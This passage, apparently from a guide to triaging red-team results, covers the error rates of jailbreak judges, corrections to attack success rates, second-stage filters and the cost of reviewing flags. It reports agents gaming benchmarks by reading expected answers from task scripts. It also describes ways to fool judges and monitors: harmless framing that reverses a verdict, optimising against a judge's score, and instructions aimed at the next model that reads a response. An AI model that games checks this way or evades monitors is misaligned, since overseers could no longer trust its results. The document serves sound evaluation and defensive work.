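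The study provides little evidence about recall. People labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, because most of the others were refusals and labelling them would have used up the budget. Any harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed are therefore absent from the data, and their number is unknown. They may well be hard for other judges to catch too, in which case the four judges' recall on this sample would overstate their actual recall.

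The same choice makes the judges' accuracy lower than it would be on a whole batch. One judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless response in the test, while a real batch contains many plain refusals that most judges classify correctly. The near-chance accuracy is therefore better evidence of how well another judge can sort existing flags than of how well it would do on a whole batch.

A judge's measured accuracy also depends on how the labellers defined harm. They counted a response as harmful if the model showed intent to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. A judge built to look for usable instructions would disagree with many of those labels even when working as intended.

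Some changes in style affect a judge much less. METR rewrote the reasoning traces in its MALT dataset to be shorter, vaguer or in several languages, and its monitors' results were relatively unaffected. A team can't assume either that a judge will fail on new material or that it will stay accurate, so it needs some new labels whenever the attacks or the target model change.

Schwinn and colleagues also assembled a set of 41 requests on which the judges were more reliable, averaging 70% accuracy. Using this set could make comparisons between published attacks fairer. But a team preparing a release can't drop the other 59 requests, and would do better to give them more human review.

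### Precise judges that miss most failures

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) used 596 responses from the HarmBench classifier's validation set, each labelled by three people. Unlike the previous study, it can measure recall because it includes responses that a judge would not flag. Gao compared the classifier with three small general-purpose models, which were given a short prompt asking whether the response complied with the harmful request. The published figures imply that 270 of the responses (45%) were harmful. The last two columns below are calculated from that count.

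| Judge | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 81.0% | 64.8% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 94.0% | 17.4% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 88.9% | 5.9% | 1% | 3% |

The attack success rate for the same responses would range from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. The judge with the highest precision missed more than four-fifths of the harmful responses. A team that had labelled only the responses that each judge flagged would not have seen those misses, and would have thought this judge the best of the four.

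The HarmBench classifier was right 90% of the time in Gao's study but did little better than chance in the study by Schwinn and colleagues. Part of the gap probably comes from the selection of hard cases in the Schwinn study, and part from real differences in attacks, models and definitions. We can't tell from the two studies how much each contributes. Gao's figure may also overstate the classifier's accuracy, because the data came from the classifier's own validation set.

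Gao tested only small open models with untuned prompts, so the low recall may be partly due to the prompts' wording. The results are weak evidence of how a frontier model with a carefully written rubric would perform. Gao also found that adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful answer could reverse a judge's verdict, and that the prompted judges were much more easily misled than the classifier. Attacked outputs can contain such framing by accident, so the labelled sample should include some outputs that do.

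Tuning a judge's prompt can hide a drop in recall. If a team reads every transcript the judge has flagged as severe and rewrites the rubric until those flags are correct, precision on severe cases will rise. But the new wording may also exclude real failures, and nobody will notice unless someone labels transcripts that the new version leaves unflagged.

At 1% prevalence instead of 45%, the classifier's precision would be only about 6%. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news account of a study from November 2026, reports that AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking in agent logs, and gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches, or 40% precision. These figures are hard to apply without knowing the prevalence. If both describe the same monitor, its false-positive rate could be 1.5% if 1% of runs contain reward hacking,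 or 16% if 10% do.

A judge's scores need a similar adjustment before a team treats them as probabilities. To calibrate them, the team groups its labelled transcripts by score and calculates the share of real failures in each group. Suppose half of all transcripts in the sample are failures, and the share in the top group is 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1. In a batch with 1% prevalence, the odds before scoring are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for the same score become 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%. This assumes that failures and harmless transcripts each receive that score as often as they did in the sample.

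### False successes from repeated attempts

Many attacks try the same request repeatedly, and researchers often count the request as broken if the judge flags any response. Suppose a judge has a false-positive rate of 1% and a model refuses all 100 attempts at a request. The chance that the judge flags at least one refusal is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Over many such requests, the attack would have a reported success rate of about 63% even though it never worked. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the reported success rate would be over 99%.

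Best-of-N can make 10,000 attempts, so even a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 can give a 63% chance of at least one false success. Selecting the response with the highest judge score increases the risk, because harmless text can also score highly if the judge misclassifies it. An attack that optimises against the judge's score has the same weakness, even if its designers did not intend to exploit the judge.

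The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent. But responses to the same request tend to be similar, so a judge may wrongly flag many responses to one request as successes and none to another. For the same average false-positive rate, the false flags are then concentrated in fewer requests than if the errors were independent.

Repeated attempts do find real failures, and a model that complies once in 100 tries has a weakness that a persistent user could exploit. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag independently had a 22% chance of being real, the chance of at least one real flag would be 71% with five flags and 92% with ten. But if the model always refuses a request, every flag for it will be false, and collecting more will not help. A person has to read the flags for each request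 until one turns out to be real or none are left. Reports should also state the number of attempts per request, since a success rate after 100 tries isn't comparable with one after a single try.

### Correcting the attack success rate

When a team can't check every flag, it can estimate the true rate from the judge's measured errors. Let *q* be the share of transcripts that the judge flags, *p* the true share of failures and *r* the judge's recall. Specificity, *s*, is the share of harmless transcripts that the judge leaves unflagged, or one minus the false-positive rate. The flags consist of failures that the judge caught and harmless transcripts that it flagged by mistake:

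*q* = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1)

The numerator subtracts the flags the judge would raise in a batch with no failures. The denominator is the rate at which the judge flags failures minus the rate at which it flags harmless transcripts.

At the loose threshold in the invented batch, *q* is 5.85%, *r* is 90% and *s* is 95%. The formula gives 0.0085/0.85, or 1%, which is the true rate. At the strict threshold, it gives 0.0069/0.69, also 1%.

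When failures are rare, the corrected rate is very sensitive to specificity. If the team assumed a specificity of 94% for the loose threshold instead of 95%, the corrected rate would be −0.2%. At 96%, it would be 2.2%. An error in recall matters far less. Assuming 80% recall instead of 90% would raise the estimate only to 1.1%. A negative rate means the judge raised fewer flags than its assumed false-positive rate would produce in a batch with no failures. The team should recheck the specificity and report an interval, because replacing the negative number with zero would hide how uncertain the estimate is.

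Measuring specificity to within one percentage point at the loose threshold takes about 1,800 labelled harmless transcripts, or 300 hours of labelling at 10 minutes each. Even then, the team couldn't distinguish a batch with no failures from one with twice as many as this batch. With the same labels, the team could measure the strict threshold's specificity to within about half a point and the corrected failure rate to within about 0.7 points. A strict threshold can therefore be better for estimating the failure rate, even though it catches fewer failures.

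A weak judge makes the correction less stable. If half the sample is harmful and the judge is 57% accurate, the denominator, *r* + *s* − 1, is only 0.14, so any error in the numerator grows about sevenfold. If the judge guesses at random, the denominator is zero and the flag rate contains no information about the true rate.

Schwinn et al. and Gao use a simpler correction, which multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision. This gives the share of transcripts that are both real failures and flagged, *p* × *r*, so it leaves out every failure the judge missed. In the invented batch, it gives 0.9% at the loose threshold and 0.7% at the strict one. On Gao's data, where the true rate is 45%, it gives 44% for the classifier, 29% for Phi-3.5-mini, 8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 3% for Qwen2.5-3B. Gao notes that the correction does not fix low recall.

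Multiplying the flag rate by precision requires labels only for flagged transcripts and can't give a negative rate. The result is a reasonable lower estimate if the precision comes from the same batch, but precision from another batch can make it badly wrong. At 1% prevalence, Gao's classifier would flag about 17% of transcripts, and multiplying by its published precision of 83.5% would give an estimated rate of 14%.

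*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, states that its largest model passed 500 of 712 trials on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark. A judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, flagged 24 of those passes as reward hacking, and scoring all 24 as failures lowered the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%. That adjustment assumes that every flag was correct and that the judge missed nothing. The true number of hacked passes could be lower, depending on the judge's specificity. If its recall were 90% and its specificity 99%, the formula would give about 21 hacked passes. If its specificity were 95%, false positives alone could account for all 24 flags.

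The content of the flags makes that second reading less likely. In eight of them, the agent read the expected answer in plain text from the task's scripts, which is easy to verify. All 24 flags come from 10 of the 89 tasks. This clustering is consistent with exploitable flaws in those tasks, although a judge could also misread the same few tasks repeatedly. At 10 minutes each, a person could check all 24 flags in four hours, far less time than it would take to measure the judge's specificity well enough to correct the rate.

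## Filtering flags before a person sees them

At the loose threshold, reviewers of the invented batch have 585 flags to check, and 495 of them are false. A stricter threshold shortens the queue but misses 20 more real failures. The team could instead keep the loose threshold and run a second automated check on the flags. This check covers 585 transcripts rather than the judge's 10,000, so it can be slower and more expensive per transcript.

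### How a second check changes the odds

As in the earlier calculation of precision, the key measure is a check's likelihood ratio, which is its recall divided by its false-positive rate. The judge's likelihood ratio at the loose threshold is 18.

Suppose a batch has *R* real failures and *H* harmless transcripts. A judge with recall *r*₁ and false-positive rate *f*₁ flags *R* × *r*₁ failures and *H* × *f*₁ harmless transcripts. The second check then passes a share *r*₂ of those failures and a share *f*₂ of those harmless transcripts. Dividing the remaining failures by the remaining harmless transcripts gives

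odds that a remaining flag is real = (*R*/*H*) × (*r*₁/*f*₁) × (*r*₂/*f*₂)

So each check multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio. But *r*₂ and *f*₂ are rates among flags, and a team may have measured the second check on ordinary transcripts. Those measured rates apply to flags only if the two checks err independently. The second check must be no more likely to flag a harmless transcript that the judge flagged than any other harmless transcript, and no more likely to catch a failure that the judge caught than any other failure.

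*Agentic Security* works through an example in which 5% of attacks succeed. The first judge looks for telltale phrases, such as an agreeable opening, and has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3. Out of 1,000 attempts, it flags 45 of the 50 successes and 285 of the 950 failed attacks, for a precision of 14%. The second judge, which has a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, reviews those flags. It keeps about 38 of the 45 successes and 29 of the 285 false flags, raising precision to 57%. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 19 by the judges' likelihood ratios, 3 and 8.5, gives the equivalent odds of 25.5 to 19.

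The queue shrinks from 330 flags to 67, but recall falls from 0.90 to 0.765 because the second judge also discards about seven real successes. That judge can't recover the five that the first judge missed. All of these numbers are model calculations using error rates that the paper calls illustrative, and its authors had not yet built the second judge for their own platform.

The same second judge would cut the invented batch's loose queue from 585 flags to 126, of which about 77 would be real. Checking all 126 would take 21 hours. The strict threshold takes 28 hours and finds 70 failures, so the second judge would find more failures in less time if its errors were independent of the first judge's.

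### When both judges make the same mistakes

Every harmless transcript in the queue is one that the first judge flagged by mistake. A similar second judge may well make the same mistake, for example by flagging a refusal because it quotes the harmful request. *Agentic Security* describes this with a parameter for how often the second judge behaves like the first. The table below uses a simple version, in which the second judge copies the first on some share of the flags and judges the rest independently. The other numbers come from the example above.

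| Share of flags on which the second judge copies the first | Flags left per 1,000 attempts | Real successes among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 38 | 57% |
| 20% | 119 | 40 | 33% |
| 50% | 198 | 42 | 21% |
| All | 330 | 45 | 14% |

Copying on a fifth of the flags is enough to lose more than half of the gain in precision.

Real judges share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave judges pairs of responses and asked which was better. Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. At that correlation, when one model is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with about 8% if their errors were independent.

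Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Hossain and colleagues' main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. Its average correlation was 0.21, which makes it equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts its own panel of nine at between 2.0 and 2.4.

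Switching to another company's model may not help much. In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, frontier judges from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more correlation between models from the same developer, but also between accurate models, whoever made them. Pairing a frontier judge with a small open-weight one gave a correlation of only 0.07, but the small judges were right only about two-thirds of the time, so a filter built on one could discard many real failures.

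Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the benchmark. When judges are right 92% of the time, a few wrong reference labels would make them all seem wrong on the same items. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed the correlation, but the test they report used the small models, which make many more errors of their own.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested judges in sequence on grading tasks such as student essays and chatbot replies. A cheap classifier called Jev graded everything and passed its least certain verdicts to a language model. The best of these sequences was only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50%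 if their errors had been independent. The sequences did save money, because the language models cost at least 16 times as much as Jev.

Neither study used red-team transcripts, so a team can't use them to estimate the correlation between its own checks' errors. It doesn't need that estimate if it measures the second check's rates on labelled flags from the first judge instead of on a general sample. Those rates already include the effect of shared errors, so the formula holds without assuming independence.

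### Checks that rely on different evidence

Checking a flag with two prompts to the same model can take twice as long without adding an independent judgment. *Agentic Security* recommends that the second check use a different provider's model, a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule about something the first model can't fake. The last two options look more promising because frontier models make many of the same errors.

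Some filtering rules are very simple. Microsoft's *Refusal Scorer*, a documentation page for its red-teaming toolkit PyRIT, describes judges that give high harm scores to refusals such as "Sorry I can't help you build a bomb". Its solution is a separate check only for whether the model refused. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a judge that flagged responses containing only markers for unknown text or the end of a text. The researchers using that judge filtered these responses out. A second language model might have made the same mistake, but a rule that checks for actual words would not.

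For agents, a check can look at what happened instead of what the model wrote. *GreyZone* (2026), a study of attacks on AI applications, counted a credential as stolen only if the protected value appeared in a reply the attacker could see. A cooperative answer or a tool call was not enough. The study recommends pairing outcome checks with the record of the agent's actions, which shows how the outcome came about. Outcome checks also resist instructions in the target's response that are addressed to the next model that reads it, which can fool both judges at once.

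Repeating the attack tests a flag more directly than getting another opinion on the same transcript. But a language model's behaviour varies between attempts, so one failure to reproduce the result is a poor reason to discard the flag.

### Attempts without a verdict

Some attempts produce no clear verdict on whether the attack succeeded, because the connection fails, a content filter blocks the response, the judge's reply is unreadable, or the response complies only in part. Some pipelines record these as failed attacks, which keeps them out of the human review queue.

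*Agentic Security* gives a formula for the effect of transcripts the judge can't score. If these make up a share *u*₁ of the real failures and a share *u*₀ of the harmless transcripts, the judge's recall falls from *r* to *r* × (1 − *u*₁) and its false-positive rate falls from *f* to *f* × (1 − *u*₀). In the earlier example, the judge can't score 50 transcripts, 10 of which are real failures, so *u*₁ is 10% and *u*₀ is 0.4%. At the loose threshold, recall drops from 90% to 81% but precision drops only from 15.4% to 14.1%, so a team that watches precision would probably not notice the lost recall.

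The paper argues that the lost cases are often the most severe. It assumes that blocked, truncated and half-compliant responses are more likely than others to come from attacks that were working. The paper doesn't measure this, and content filters also block harmless text, but the argument is plausible enough to justify reading these transcripts.

Each kind of missing verdict needs different handling. If the connection failed, the team can run the attempt again. DefectDojo, a tool for tracking security findings, treats such errors as showing nothing about the target. When PyRIT could not reach a verdict on an attempt, DefectDojo marks it for human review but gives it a severity of "low". Reviewers who sort by severity would read these attempts last, so a separate queue is safer.

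Blocked responses are harder to classify because the right label depends on what the team is testing. According to Microsoft's *true false scorers* page, PyRIT's refusal check counts a fully blocked response as a refusal without calling a model, and evaluates a partly blocked one as usual. Counting a fully blocked response as a refusal is reasonable in a test of the whole product, since the user saw nothing harmful. In a test of the model, it could hide that the model complied and only the filter stopped the response. *ACEA* (2026), a system that pits attacking and defending models against each other, therefore records one harm score for what the user would have seen and another for the unfiltered output.

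*ACEA* also shows why partial successes need their own category. When it recorded outcomes as two yes-or-no values, the scores for a 30-round battle added up to only 27. Adding a middle grade fixed this. But when the system can't read the judge's reply, it still records conservative default scores instead of marking the verdict as missing.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* for its evaluation tool, Inspect, counts an unreadable answer from the tested model as wrong but leaves an attempt unscored if the grading model's verdict is unreadable. Inspect excludes unscored attempts from the averages and reports how many there were. This count can be too low when a team repeats each prompt, because by default a prompt with one scored and one unscored attempt counts as scored. Red teams should therefore count unscored attempts from the individual records.

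Leaving these attempts out of the average doesn't remove the bias. If reviewers confirm all 90 failures among the 9,950 scored transcripts, the failure rate is 0.90%, almost the same as if the other 50 were counted as unsuccessful attacks. Until someone reads those 50, the team should report a range, from 0.9% if none is a failure to 1.4% if all are.

### What filters discard

The best available evidence on what a filter discards comes from software security, where a finding is a claimed flaw in a program. Error rates in that field may not carry over to harmful model outputs.

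*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) describes an AI agent that searches for security flaws and filters its own findings. A second model reviews each proposed finding against its evidence, and ordinary code enforces the verdict. Moutesidis fixed the experiment's design and statistical tests in advance, then ran the agent ten times with this filter and ten times without it on a deliberately vulnerable web shop. Median precision was 47.1% with the filter and 35.3% without it (*p* = 0.0087).

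Median recall on a list of 20 known flaws was 25% with the filtering stage and 20% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.158). The study set no margin for treating the two as equal, so it doesn't show that filtering left recall intact.

A follow-up with 40 runs on two targets examined the discarded findings. The full system kept 76 of 81 real findings, or 93.8%. Moutesidis had required 95% confidence that it kept at least 90%, but the lower bound was 87.5%. The agent had carried out one of the lost attacks, an account takeover, but the system had masked the part of the evidence that the second model needed to quote.

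The filter also removed only 22.6% of the false findings. It passed 93.8% of real findings and 77.4% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, far below the 8.5 in the *Agentic Security* example. On the loose queue in the invented batch, such a filter would leave about 468 of the 585 flags, raise precision from 15% to 18% and lose five or six real failures.

These figures are provisional because a model graded the findings, and a planned human check had not yet taken place. The grader came from the same model family as the agent, so it may share some of the agent's errors. An earlier version of the grading showed the grader only a summary of each finding, and the grader wrongly rejected findings whose proof was stored elsewhere. For a while, this made the full system look like the worst one tested. An automated filter that sees only a summary could discard real findings in the same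 way.

*HoF-Bench* used up to three rounds of model review and a final arbiter to decide which findings to keep. A replay of the stored verdicts showed that only the full process rejected the 645 findings mentioned earlier. These included 70 strict matches to real vulnerabilities and 28 partial matches. If the automated matching is right, at least 11% of these rejections were mistakes, counting only the strict matches. The share could be higher because the benchmark never established that the unmatched findings were false.

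Yet across all models and settings, the full process ended with slightly more rediscovered vulnerabilities than a single review (1,007 against 974). Both results can hold because the arbiter could restore findings that the first round had rejected, and a vulnerability still counts if one report of it is lost but another survives. Duplicate reports likewise protect a red team that counts failure modes from a filter's mistakes, except when a failure mode appears in only one transcript. The replay is an imperfect guide to a shorter review, since each later round had read the earlier verdicts. The benchmark's makers sell a vulnerability scanner, and their study measured only recall.

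Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* (2026) gives the most detailed account of a filter in daily use. Elastic, a software company, pays outside researchers who report security flaws, and an engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes to assess a typical report. Elastic's system analyses a report for about $2. A second review assesses the report before receiving the first analysis, and if their conclusions fundamentally differ, the report goes straight to an engineer. The system succeeds in about half of its attempts to reproduce a flaw. Engineers still make the final decision on every report.

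Elastic reports that the system agreed with its engineers on 85% of 764 past reports. This figure counts the engineers' own mistakes as correct answers, and it doesn't show how many valid reports the system would reject. On a smaller sample of 300 that Elastic used for tuning, accuracy reached 84% and precision 68%. With those results, recall (the share of valid reports the system accepts) would be 90% if 31% of the reports were valid, but only 50% if 22% were. In the second case, a system that rejected every report would have agreed with the engineers 78% of the time.

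The 85% may also be optimistic for new reports, since Elastic adjusted its rules using its full history of more than 3,300 reports. The company had not yet published accuracy figures for live use. The full history also revealed weaknesses that had not appeared in the tuning sample, including being too strict with one common type of web flaw.

A red team can get much of a filter's benefit without discarding any flags by using the filter's verdicts to set the reading order. With 60 hours and the independent second judge from the first example, reviewers of the invented batch would read the 126 flags that passed the filter and then 234 of the 459 that did not. They would find about 83 failures, compared with 77 if they read only the flags that passed and 79 if they had no filter and read the strict flags first.

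## Weighing the cost of checking against the cost of a missed failure

Reviewers who have a reading order for the flags still need to decide when to stop. Whether the next flag is worth checking depends on how long the check takes, how likely the flag is to be real, and how much damage the failure would do if the developer missed it.

### A threshold for checking a flag

OpenAI has published a formula for a similar decision. Its coding agent, Codex, reviews pull requests (proposed changes to a body of code) and comments on possible bugs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that the expected benefit of a comment should outweigh the expected cost of checking it and of its being wrong:

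expected value = *P* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *P*) × *F*

Here *P* is the probability that the comment is correct, and *S* is the loss that a correct comment avoids. *V* is the cost of having a person verify the comment, which applies whether or not the comment is correct. *F* is the further damage from a false alarm.

The same formula works for a red-team flag. Checking the flag pays if the expected value is above zero, which means that

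*P* × (*S* + *F*) > *V* + *F*

Dividing both sides by *S* + *F* gives the threshold:

*P* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*)

The three costs need a common unit, and reviewer-hours work for most failures. In the invented batch, a check takes 10 minutes, so *V* is 1/6 of an hour. Suppose a false alarm adds another half hour.

| Loss avoided (*S*) | Threshold with *F* = 1/2 | Threshold with *F* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
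| 1 hour | 44% | 17% |
| 5 hours | 12% | 3.3% |
| 20 hours | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 100 hours | 0.7% | 0.2% |

If missing a failure would lose the team 20 hours, reviewers should check a flag that has only a 1-in-30 chance of being real. If it would lose them one hour, they should skip even an average flag from the strict threshold, since only 41.4% of those are real. A team that uses one threshold for every kind of failure will therefore check too many flags for trivial failures or too few for serious ones.

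Because *P* falls with prevalence, the team needs a higher judge score to reach the same threshold after each round of fixes.

### What the costs include

In code review, a false alarm can distract a developer, lead to a bad change or make people trust the tool less. A red-team reviewer who correctly rejects a false flag loses only the checking time, which *V* already covers, so *F* comes mainly from false flags that reviewers accept. If they wrongly accept 5% of false flags, and each mistake wastes 10 hours of engineers' time, *F* is half an hour per false flag.

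Catching a failure usually prevents less than the full harm it would do, because monitoring after release might catch it anyway and fixing it takes work. Reviewers also miss some of the real failures they check. If they recognise 90% of them, checking a real failure worth 20 hours saves only 18 on average, and the threshold rises from 3.3% to 3.6%.

Checking can take longer than a team expects. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk with the same title as the OpenAI post, Trębacz (2025) describes Codex comments on her own code that she first thought were wrong. She needed an hour of close reading to see that Codex was right. She also says that experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate comments found it hard to judge them on code they didn't maintain. If checks in the invented batch took an hour each, the threshold for a 20-hour failure would rise from 3.3% to 7.3%.

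### The cost of finding one more failure

Checking the 416 flags added by the looser threshold takes 69.3 hours, or about 3.5 hours for each of the 20 real failures among them. If false alarms do no harm beyond the time spent checking them, the looser threshold is worth using whenever catching a failure is worth more than about 3.5 hours of checking.

With *F* at half an hour, the 396 false flags add 198 hours, which brings the total to 267.3 hours, or 13.4 hours per failure. Because there are almost 20 false flags for each real one, every extra half hour spent per false flag adds about 10 hours per failure. A team deciding how loose to make its judge should therefore find out how much time each false flag takes up beyond the check itself before it spends much effort on timing the checks.

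Loosening the threshold finds 20 failures beyond the first 70, but each takes 13.4 hours to find, including time spent on false alarms. If a missed failure loses the team five hours, loosening the threshold would leave the team about 167 hours worse off. The average over all 585 loose flags is misleading because the first 70 failures take only 1.1 hours each, which brings the average down to 3.8 hours per failure, less than the five hours lost to a miss.

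The team doesn't know the precision of the added flags until it has checked some. It could check a random 60 of the 416 in 10 hours. If three were real, the estimate would be 5%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 14%. Finding each failure would then take between about 4 and 40 hours. That range is narrow enough to decide whether checking is worthwhile if the team would lose one hour or 100 hours to a missed failure, but not if it would lose 15.

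### Ranking flags when time is short

A fixed review budget may run out before reviewers have checked every flag above the threshold. They then need to start with the flags where checking prevents the most loss per minute. Prioritizing by severity alone ignores checking time, and a long agent transcript can take much longer to check than a short chat. The example below uses three invented flags and leaves out false-alarm costs to keep the arithmetic simple.

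| Flag | Probability real | Loss avoided | Checking time | Expected loss avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult in a short chat | 60% | 1 hour | 2 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Reckless financial advice | 30% | 10 hours | 15 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Hidden change in a long agent transcript | 10% | 100 hours | 2 hours | 5 minutes |

If the queue held enough different flags of each kind, two hours of checking would avoid 24 hours of loss on financial advice flags, or 36 on insult flags. Ranking by probability times loss would instead put the agent transcript first, because its expected loss of 10 hours is the highest of any single flag.

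Those totals assume that each flag shows a new problem. Duplicates are worth far less, so reviewers should re-rank the queue as they confirm findings.

Ranking findings by expected loss avoided per minute of review pushes long transcripts towards the end of the queue, which reviewers may never reach. Some of the most damaging agent failures may be visible only in those transcripts. Reserving part of the review budget for them lowers the estimated loss avoided, but it protects the team if it has underestimated the harm from missing those failures.

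The same calculation shows whether the budget is too small. In the earlier example, reviewers with 60 hours read all the strict flags and 191 of the added ones, leaving 225 unread. At *S* = 20 and *F* = 1/2, reading six more flags takes an hour and avoids about 5.8 hours of loss, but false alarms take away about 2.9 hours. The remaining gain of 2.9 hours exceeds the hour spent reading, so the team should ask for the 37.5 hours it needs to finish the queue.

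### The case for precision

Trębacz and colleagues put precision ahead of recall for code review. They argue that people bypass a slow or noisy tool, so they accepted "modestly reduced recall in exchange for high signal quality and developer trust".

Suppose a judge with 90% recall produces so many false alarms that people properly examine only some of its flags, while they properly examine every flag from a judge with 70% recall. People will find more failures with the first judge only if they properly examine at least 78% of its flags. Reviewers also tend to become less accurate as a queue grows, which raises that figure.

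By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company, and over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors acted on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of those on pull requests by people.

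These results are good evidence that developers find the tool useful, but they measure precision only roughly. A developer may reject a correct comment, as Trębacz nearly did, or make an unnecessary change to satisfy a wrong one. People who react to comments may also differ from those who don't. The figures don't measure recall either, since they cover only the bugs that received a comment. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged pull requests needed later bug fixes, but they don't say how many fewer.

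The balance between precision and recall can be adjusted. Developers can instruct OpenAI's code reviewer to report only the most certain and critical bugs or to share as many findings as possible. Some changes improve both precision and recall. When OpenAI let a GPT-5 reviewer read the whole codebase and run code, instead of showing it only the proposed change, the reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Before accepting a trade-off, a red team could look for similar gains by giving its judge the full record of an agent's actions.

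### Which case a red team resembles

For checks during training, Trębacz and colleagues reverse their preference. A program scores the code a model writes, and those scores shape what the model learns. They want this program to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it is over-sensitive. Their formula helps to explain why. No person verifies each score, so *V* is close to zero, and one false alarm among many scores probably does little damage. When both are that low, even an unlikely error is worth flagging.

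Triage before release falls between the two cases. A person has to check each flag, as in code review, but red-team reviewers do this as their job, so they are less likely than a busy developer to switch the tool off. A miss can also do more harm, because a released model may repeat the same failure with many users. These differences favour a looser judge than OpenAI would use for developers, as long as reviewers have time to check the extra flags.

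False findings do more harm once reviewers pass them on. Like the developers in OpenAI's case, the engineers who fix the model and the managers who decide on its release have other work, and a few false findings could lead them to discount the next report. A red team can therefore use a loose threshold for its own queue and require strong evidence for anything it passes on.

OpenAI warns that a single verifier used for both training and review may fail at both. A red team that trains its attackers or its model on a judge's scores should tune the judge separately for its review queue.

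### A backlog of mostly real findings

Queues also grow for reasons other than false alarms. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for security flaws. By 22 May 2026, the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six independent security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. Anthropic doesn't say how many people did this work.

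Of the 1,752 reported flaws assessed, 1,587 (90.6%) were real. At that precision, almost every report of a serious flaw would be worth checking, but 4,450 reports rated high or critical were still waiting to be checked. Elastic's engineers need 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report, so checking them all at that rate would take roughly 2,200 to 4,450 hours. The total is probably higher, because Anthropic and the firms reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity, look for existing fixes and write a detailed report.

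The firms confirmed only 1,094 of the 1,752 (62.4%) as high or critical. Anthropic projects from this rate that the full set contains nearly 3,900 such flaws. The projection assumes that the unassessed reports are as good as the assessed ones, so it would be too high if the firms began with the most promising. For a queue sorted by severity, 62.4% is the relevant figure, because more than a third of the reports at the front didn't belong there.

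Repair was even slower. Anthropic estimates that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked it to slow down to give them more time to design patches. Others asked for reports without waiting for an assessment, and Anthropic sent 1,129 of these. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the project's public dashboard as listing 1,596 disclosed flaws in total. If the two counts cover the same reports, about 71% reached maintainers before anyone had verified them. Sending an unchecked report leaves the checking to the recipient, which makes sense only if the recipient has agreed to it and knows the code better.

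In a short commentary, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier (2026) objects that almost none of the flaws have patches and that Anthropic withholds the details needed to judge its claims. Anthropic attributes the low number of patches partly to timing, since maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before publication, and partly to patches it failed to count. It also concedes that its reports add to an overloaded system. A low patch count could mean either that the findings were poor or that the maintainers were busy. The firms' assessments suggest that most of the findings were real, but Anthropic published only totals. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck found many discrepancies in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. The ledger had received only two bulk updates, and its dates didn't show when each finding had become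 public.

A red team can face the same limit if its engineers can't fix failures as quickly as reviewers confirm them. Confirming another minor failure then won't prevent any loss before release, because nobody will have time to act on it. Reviewers would do more good by checking severe flags or helping to reproduce and explain existing findings.

### Severe and irreversible harms

The expected-cost formula works best for failures that are fairly common and possible to repair. As the loss from a missed failure grows, the threshold falls towards zero. In the invented batch, the loose threshold leaves 10 failures among 9,415 unflagged transcripts. Reading them all would take 1,569 hours, or 157 hours per failure found. Adding half an hour for each false alarm raises this to 627 hours per failure. If the loss from each missed failure were greater than 627 hours, the formula would justify reading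 the entire batch. The loss from a failure that helped someone carry out a serious attack could easily be greater than that, so the formula would not help a team with 60 hours decide where to stop.

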